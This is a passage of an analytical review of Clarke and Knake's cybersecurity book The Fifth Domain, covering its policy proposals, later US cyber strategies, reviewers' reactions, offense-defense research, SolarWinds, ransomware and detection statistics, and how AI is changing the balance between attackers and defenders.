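Clarke thinks it "ridiculous" that each civilian agency has to protect its own network. The government's personnel office, for instance, had to defend itself against the Chinese army, and lost security-clearance records that included Clarke's. He and Knake want Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to protect all the civilian agencies, and they want it to have more money and a corps of senior specialists to do so. They also propose a federal service to sell low-cost IT and security to states, cities and counties. Central protection would use scarce experts better, though an intruder who got into the central service might reach every agency it served.

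Clarke and Knake would also make the federal government responsible for protecting at least federal elections, which county officials mostly run. Clarke wants regulation to set security standards for these elections, and Howard reports that the book would let the military help defend them.

Otherwise the military would protect only its own networks and weapons, its contractors, and the private infrastructure it needs to do its job. The last category could grow, because in the Iran and Israel scenario the military needs ports, railways and the power grid, which make up a large part of the infrastructure that everyone else needs.

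Clarke wanted more offensive cyber operations than Obama had allowed, but with decisions made at a higher level than under Trump, and with arms control alongside them. Thompson says Clarke and Knake endorse the Trump administration's more aggressive approach, and Clarke welcomed Cyber Command's new authority to hack adversaries in peacetime. Under Obama, he said, so many lawyers were involved that nothing could happen. But he told The Cipher Brief that the Trump administration had gone "too extreme in the opposite direction" by letting a Pentagon committee below the defense secretary make decisions.

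The book's main diplomatic proposal is a "Schengen Accord for the Internet", named after the agreement that opened borders between European countries. Like-minded countries would keep the internet open among themselves and set terms for outsiders who wanted access. Clarke's model is the Financial Action Task Force, in which a few countries agreed on rules against money laundering, passed them into law and then invited others to join. Knake's *Weaponizing Digital Trade* later developed the idea into a proposal for a trade zone of democracies.

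An article in Responsible Statecraft (2020) objects that such a bloc would force countries to choose between America and China, and some would choose China. The money-laundering precedent doesn't fully answer this objection, because joining that group never required a country to give up a rival one. In April 2022, the United States and 61 other countries issued a Declaration for the Future of the Internet, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The declaration stated shared principles but did not create a bloc with terms of entry.

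### What became policy

In May 2021 criminals used ransomware to attack Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast. The company paid $4.4 million to unlock its computers. Regional gasoline stocks fell by 4.6 million barrels and prices had their largest spike in nearly seven years, according to MITRE's *Breaking the Ransomware Cycle* (2021). The Transportation Security Administration then imposed cybersecurity requirements on pipelines. Its July 2021 order prescribed specific measures, but after operators complained, the agency rewrote it a year later to focus on results.

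In April 2022, Knake testified for the White House (*Mobilizing our Cyber Defenses*, 2022) that the administration had prioritized stronger controls in sectors "where we have authority to do so". For companies whose failure could harm the whole country, it was considering both priority support and "tailored obligations". His testimony was more cautious than in 2019, as one would expect from an official speaking for an administration.

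Knake then oversaw the day-to-day work on the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (March 2023), according to The Record's *White House cyber official Rob Knake to depart*. The strategy said that the lack of mandatory requirements had produced "inadequate and inconsistent outcomes". It called for performance-based minimum requirements for critical infrastructure and for regulators to remove conflicts between their rules. Agencies would use their existing powers and ask Congress for any others they needed. It also sought to make software companies liable for insecure products, which would also require Congress to act, and promised to explore a federal backstop for insurers after a catastrophic attack.

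Much of this resembles the book, but the call for mandates predates it. The Chertoff Group notes that President Obama supported an unsuccessful attempt in Congress to pass them in 2011 and 2012. The strategy left out the book's more unusual ideas. It urged victims not to pay ransoms but did not propose fining those who did, and it did not require bonds for personal data. CISA was to help expand shared security services, but civilian agencies remained responsible for their own systems.

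Officials soon had another reason to want mandates. In 2024 the national cyber director told Congress that the presence of Chinese military hackers in civilian infrastructure was an "unacceptable risk". By then one of the requirements the strategy had cited as progress was gone. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency had told states to check the cybersecurity of water systems during regular inspections. Three states sued, a federal appeals court suspended the requirement, and the agency withdrew it that October. The pipeline requirements were still in place in November 2024, when the director defended them in his speech.

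In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but the requirement won't apply until CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. That version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The rule won't require companies to improve their defenses, but it could give the government a count of attacks that doesn't depend on what companies choose to make public, which Clarke and Knake lacked when they counted the Fortune 500.

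The Trump administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 moves away from the 2023 strategy's emphasis on mandatory requirements for infrastructure, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes. The administration promises to streamline regulation and avoid "costly checklist[s]", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026). Clarke and the 2023 strategy also aimed to reduce duplication, but while setting minimum standards. CISA, the agency Clarke wanted to strengthen, was short of staff, and in September 2026 it was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026).

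The administration also plans incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) compares this to the long-debated idea of letting companies hack back, and raises the questions of who would approve the targets and what liability the companies would have. Clarke and Knake oppose counterattacks by companies. Thompson quotes their warning that companies could "start a war that the United States military will have to finish."

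## Reviewers' judgements and the evidence since 2019

Reviewers mostly liked *The Fifth Domain*, though several of them had ties to people or projects it praises.

Two trade reviews appeared in May 2019, two months before the book. The Publishers Weekly review called the book "a fine survey" and praised Clarke and Knake for avoiding the alarmism common in writing on the subject. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (2019) was less reassured, and concluded that attacks on banks "will keep coming" because they cost so little compared with defense. That comparison exaggerates the imbalance, since a bank's budget pays for a year's defense against all attackers, while an attacker's spending covers one attempt. The low cost of an attack is still a good reason to expect attackers who fail to try again.

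Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, interviewed Clarke and Knake for Lawfare's *The Cyberlaw Podcast*. He admired their courage in proposing "actual policy solutions to problems that many others just admire", but disagreed with about half of the book's roughly 80 proposals. Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of The Wall Street Journal, wrote that Clarke and Knake were "delivering good news and really bad news." In *Important New Book*, a writer for the venture capital firm AllegisCyber recommended Crovitz's review and called both Crovitz and Clarke good friends.

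Thompson, who teaches cyber policy at Johns Hopkins University, found the recommendations worthwhile but thought effective defense "still too rare" among companies. Many of them, he writes, think they have solved the problem by hiring one or more of the country's 3,000 cybersecurity firms, which often sell narrow products and neglect human error. Clarke advises small companies to outsource their security, but this works only if the firms they hire avoid these faults. Thompson spent 15 years at Booz Allen and discloses that the book cites two of his former colleagues there. One is Todd Inskeep, whose comparison of health insurers is among the book's main evidence.

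The Cybersecurity Canon, which recommends books to people in the field, chose *The Fifth Domain* for its Hall of Fame. Howard calls the Canon one of his pet projects and jokes that it would have been bad form not to review the book, since it mentions another of them, the Cyber Threat Alliance. Patton, Streefland and Davis (2020), in *Book Review*, recommended the book for the Hall of Fame on behalf of the Canon. Their favorite parts included its discussion of sharing threat information, which covers the alliance's work. Two of the three worked for Palo Alto Networks, a security company that co-founded the alliance.

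These ties don't make the praise insincere, but Howard, Thompson and the Canon's three reviewers all accept without checking that some companies now defend themselves successfully.

Rowe, writing for a British security magazine, was a little more skeptical. He found the book US-centric and worried that Clarke and Knake had "faith" that workable solutions would turn up. He also mentions the book's account of a CISO at a major bank who expected the bank to be largely immune to cyberattacks within five years, as it replaced old systems with ones designed to be secure. Those five years ended in about 2024, but Clarke and Knake don't name the bank, so outsiders can't check the forecast. Attackers still hit finance more often than any other industry in 2023 and 2024 among the cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, according to Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*.

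### Slayton's argument that there is no single balance

Two years before the book came out, Slayton (2017) argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that it makes sense to ask whether attackers or defenders have the advantage only for particular opponents with particular skills and goals, not for cyberspace as a whole. For each pair of opponents, she compares an operation's value to the attacker, minus its cost, with the value of defending against it, minus the cost of that defense.

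In a shorter version for policymakers, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Slayton describes a race between attackers looking for randomly scattered flaws to exploit and defenders looking for them to patch. Larger and more complex systems have more flaws, so defenders are less likely to find every one first. But good management can improve their chances. Software makers can check for common errors before release, and defenders have complete access to their own systems, while attackers have only a few ways in. Slayton concludes that attackers have succeeded mainly because defenders are badly managed and breaking in is a relatively simple goal.

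Physical sabotage is harder. Slayton's example is Stuxnet, the malware the United States and Israel used to damage Iranian centrifuges. The attackers had to know how Iranian engineers ran the machines, and much of that knowledge was probably never on a computer, so they needed spies. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. Both sides probably valued the stakes at about a hundred times what they spent, so cost is unlikely to have determined what either side did.

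That last finding is a problem for Clarke and Knake's hope of making attackers spend more. Suppose a spy agency values some designs at $100 million and can steal them for $1 million (invented figures). Doubling the cost reduces its net gain from $99 million to $98 million, so it will still attack. A ransomware gang that expects to earn $1.5 million from an attack costing $1 million will give up if the cost doubles. So raising the cost of attacks should discourage criminals long before it discourages states. But states have a limited number of skilled hackers, so higher costs may still reduce the number of targets they can pursue.

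Slayton's account supports Clarke and Knake's emphasis on governance, and it explains how one insurer can fend off attackers who ruin another. It also makes the generalization that defense can win as doubtful as the one that offense dominates. But her evidence on sabotage comes from a single operation that had to be precise and secret. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline needed no special knowledge of pipelines. They locked its business computers, and the company itself shut down the pipeline.

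Schneier, a well-known security writer, regularly says that attack is easier than defense on the internet. But in *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations* (2017), he agreed that government operations are more balanced, since they involve much more than finding and exploiting a flaw. Brandon Valeriano, reviewing Slayton's article for H-Diplo/ISSF, urged other scholars to measure the costs on both sides as she had.

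### SolarWinds

Comparing one attacker with one defender works less well when a single intrusion reaches thousands of organizations. In 2020, customers of SolarWinds, which makes network management software, installed an update in which Russian intelligence had hidden a backdoor. The update looked genuine because the attackers had tampered with the software inside SolarWinds's own systems.

Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* counts 18,000 companies as directly affected. Roughly that many received the tampered SolarWinds update, but the attackers went on to spy on only a small fraction of them. The article argues for judging the balance between offense and defense across the whole system, because policy has to deal with weaknesses that thousands of organizations share. Slayton's method suits a company deciding how to defend itself, but it would miss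 much of the danger in a supplier like SolarWinds.

Clarke and Knake advise companies to patch consistently, and a SolarWinds customer who followed that advice installed the backdoor promptly. Victims still had some chances to stop the attack later in the kill chain. For example, the backdoor had to contact its controllers, and a company could have prevented that by letting its SolarWinds server reach only a few approved internet addresses, but few companies did this. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the operation in December 2020, months after the first tampered updates went out. Other customers could then look for the same backdoor, so one detection helped many defenders, but by then the attackers had spent months inside some of the best-protected networks in the country.

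Thompson cites SolarWinds as evidence that the United States remains highly vulnerable to state attackers. The attack also weakens the inference from NotPetya. A company that had escaped NotPetya through good patching had no protection against the compromised update, and if the attackers had wanted to wipe its computers instead of reading its email, they might well have succeeded.

### Detection and losses

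In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (2025), Healey and Jain tried to measure whether defenders as a whole are gaining on attackers. Healey works at Columbia University and helped set up the Office of the National Cyber Director. Knake worked on the 2023 strategy, whose aim of shifting the advantage to defenders came partly from earlier research at Columbia.

Healey and Jain divide the evidence into threat, vulnerability and consequence. The first two seem to favor defenders. Attackers have had to adopt harder techniques since 2021, and one company that scans software reports that the share of applications free of the most common serious flaws rose from 32 percent in 2020 to 52 percent in 2025. But the consequences of attacks have mostly got worse. The table combines some of Healey and Jain's figures with newer ones from Kutscher.

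| Measure | Change | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Median time before anyone detects an intruder | More than 400 days in 2011, 11 in 2024, 14 in 2025 | Intrusions nobody ever discovers |
| Share of intrusions that victims detect themselves | 43 percent in 2024, 52 percent in 2025 | The same |
| Total ransomware payments | Down 35 percent in 2024 | Downtime, repairs and payments nobody traces |
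| Chance of an incident at the largest companies | Down by a third since 2008 | Incidents the company misses or doesn't disclose |
| Chance of an incident at small businesses | Doubled since 2008 | The same |
| Median loss per incident | Up about 15-fold since 2008 | Harm to customers and the public |

The fall in detection time since 2011 is the most encouraging finding here. Ransomware could explain part of it, since criminals who want a ransom have to announce themselves, but Healey and Jain say that detection time fell even after allowing for this. However, the figures cover only intrusions that Mandiant investigated, and detection times vary widely. In 2025 the median for espionage was 122 days. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days by hiding in devices such as routers, which usually can't run software that detects intruders. Companies often delete activity logs after 90 days, so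 investigators may not be able to tell when such an intrusion began. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the overall median from 11 days to 14 largely to an increase in these long intrusions.

For ransomware, even 14 days may be too slow. One group often breaks in and passes the access to another, which carries out the attack. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. This leaves defenders less time to act between steps, which the kill chain depends on.

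Attackers are exploiting flaws sooner, sometimes before a patch exists. Healey and Jain report that the time attackers took to exploit newly disclosed flaws fell from 63 days in 2018 to 5 in 2023, which they take as a sign that faster patching was forcing attackers to hurry. Kutscher estimates that the figure for 2025 was minus 7 days, meaning that on average attackers exploited a flaw a week before its patch came out. By Healey and Jain's reasoning, this could also be progress, since attackers would rather use old flaws than spend money on new ones. But a company that relies mainly on prompt patching also needs to segment its network and monitor it, because a patch may come too late.

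The ransomware figures are just as hard to interpret. Total payments fell, but the number of victims stayed at or near record levels and the loss from each attack grew. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, attributes the fall in payments to law enforcement, international cooperation and victims' growing refusal to pay. If more victims refuse because they can restore their own data, they have the kind of resilience Clarke and Knake hoped for. But in the worst cases, payments are a small part of the harm. The 2024 total includes the $22 million ransom for Change Healthcare but not the harm from the weeks when hospitals couldn't process claims.

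Criminals have also adapted. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that delete backups and attack the systems a company would need to rebuild its network, which leaves the victim to "pay or rebuild." These attacks are meant to prevent quick recovery, the part of the defense Knake relied on most. Companies can respond by keeping backups that nobody can alter and that are separate from the main network. Healey and Jain expected something like these attacks, and warn that stronger defenses drive out the weakest attackers and leave "fewer but fiercer predators."

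The split by company size fits the book best. The largest companies have improved while the rest of the economy has fallen behind, which is consistent with Clarke's mixture of optimism and gloom. Disclosure rules have tightened since 2008, which should have increased reported incidents, so the decline at the largest companies is probably real. But even after a decline of a third, these companies are far from immune. A company that once had a 30 percent chance of an incident each year (an invented figure) would now have a 20 percent chance, and could still expect one every five years on average.

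Losses can rise even if attackers have not improved relative to defenders. Companies depend on computers much more than they did in 2008, so the same intrusion does more damage. That damage still matters for national resilience, whatever its cause. Healey and Jain note that in 2022 most meetings of the British government's emergency committee were about ransomware.

### AI since the book

Clarke and Knake gave artificial intelligence its own chapter, "Real and artificial intelligence", but did not predict whether it would favor attackers or defenders. In 2019 Clarke told The Cipher Brief that over the next three years machine learning, quantum computing and 5G would either make people safer or erode the security companies had achieved. He told WhoWhatWhy that the outcome would depend on how people configured the new technologies, and complained that many designers were leaving security until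 later. His forecast was sensible but is hard to test, because it allowed for both outcomes.

Three years was too short. According to Kutscher, most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from ordinary human and organizational failures. Attackers were experimenting with AI, for example with malware that queries a language model during an attack to avoid detection, but he did not consider AI the direct cause of that year's breaches.

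By March 2026 some prominent people in the field expected this to change quickly. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, Morgan Adamski, Alex Stamos and Mandiant founder Kevin Mandia told Otto (2026) that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them, that attackers were developing exploits more quickly, and that most organizations were not prepared.

Finding flaws helps both sides, as in Slayton's race. Which side gains more depends on what happens next. An attacker needs one working exploit. For the defense, the software's maker has to write and test a fix, and then every customer has to check that it doesn't break anything and install it, perhaps by shutting down machines that people are using. Suppose both sides learn of a flaw on the same day, attackers need 20 days to exploit it and a company needs 40 days to install the fix. The company is exposed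 for 20 days. If AI reduces the attackers' time to 1 day and the company's to 30, both sides have become faster, but the company is now exposed for 29 days. (All these numbers are invented.)

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews the research and finds that scholars lean toward the view that offense has the advantage, but don't agree on it. The paper leaves that dispute open and examines a separate question, which way AI may shift the balance. Even if AI helps attackers more than defenders for a few years, a well-run bank could still be safer than a badly run one.

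Companies can't just patch as fast as possible, because a hurried patch can itself cause a failure. In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration, the National Security Agency and JPMorgan, despite the bank's large security budget. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report for the Associated Press that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" sign that the outages were connected or that an attack was involved. The reporters add that organizations are racing to patch flaws that AI tools have uncovered, and that this rush can lead to glitches, though they don't show that it caused any particular outage. Bank customers are harmed when they can't reach their money, whether or not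 a hacker is responsible, so Clarke and Knake's resilient company would have to recover from its own mistakes as well as from attacks.

Other experts think organizations can test and largely control the risks from AI with established security measures, according to Johnson (2026) in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said in September 2026 that AI had exposed long-standing problems instead of creating new ones, according to Starks (2026) in *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. Cairncross thought this made basic cyber hygiene critical. Clarke had dismissed that phrase in 2019. "I don't know what the hell that means," he told The CyberWire, and said that money was what mattered.

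If the flaws are old, AI may eventually favor defenders, at least in new software. A software maker can run the same tools on its own code before release, when attackers can't yet exploit the flaws, and each fix then protects every customer. Old software is harder to protect. Healey and Jain point out that critical infrastructure still runs on code whose makers no longer issue security updates. AI can find flaws in that code too, but the makers won't patch them, so the owner of a pipeline or water plant has to isolate the system or pay to replace it.
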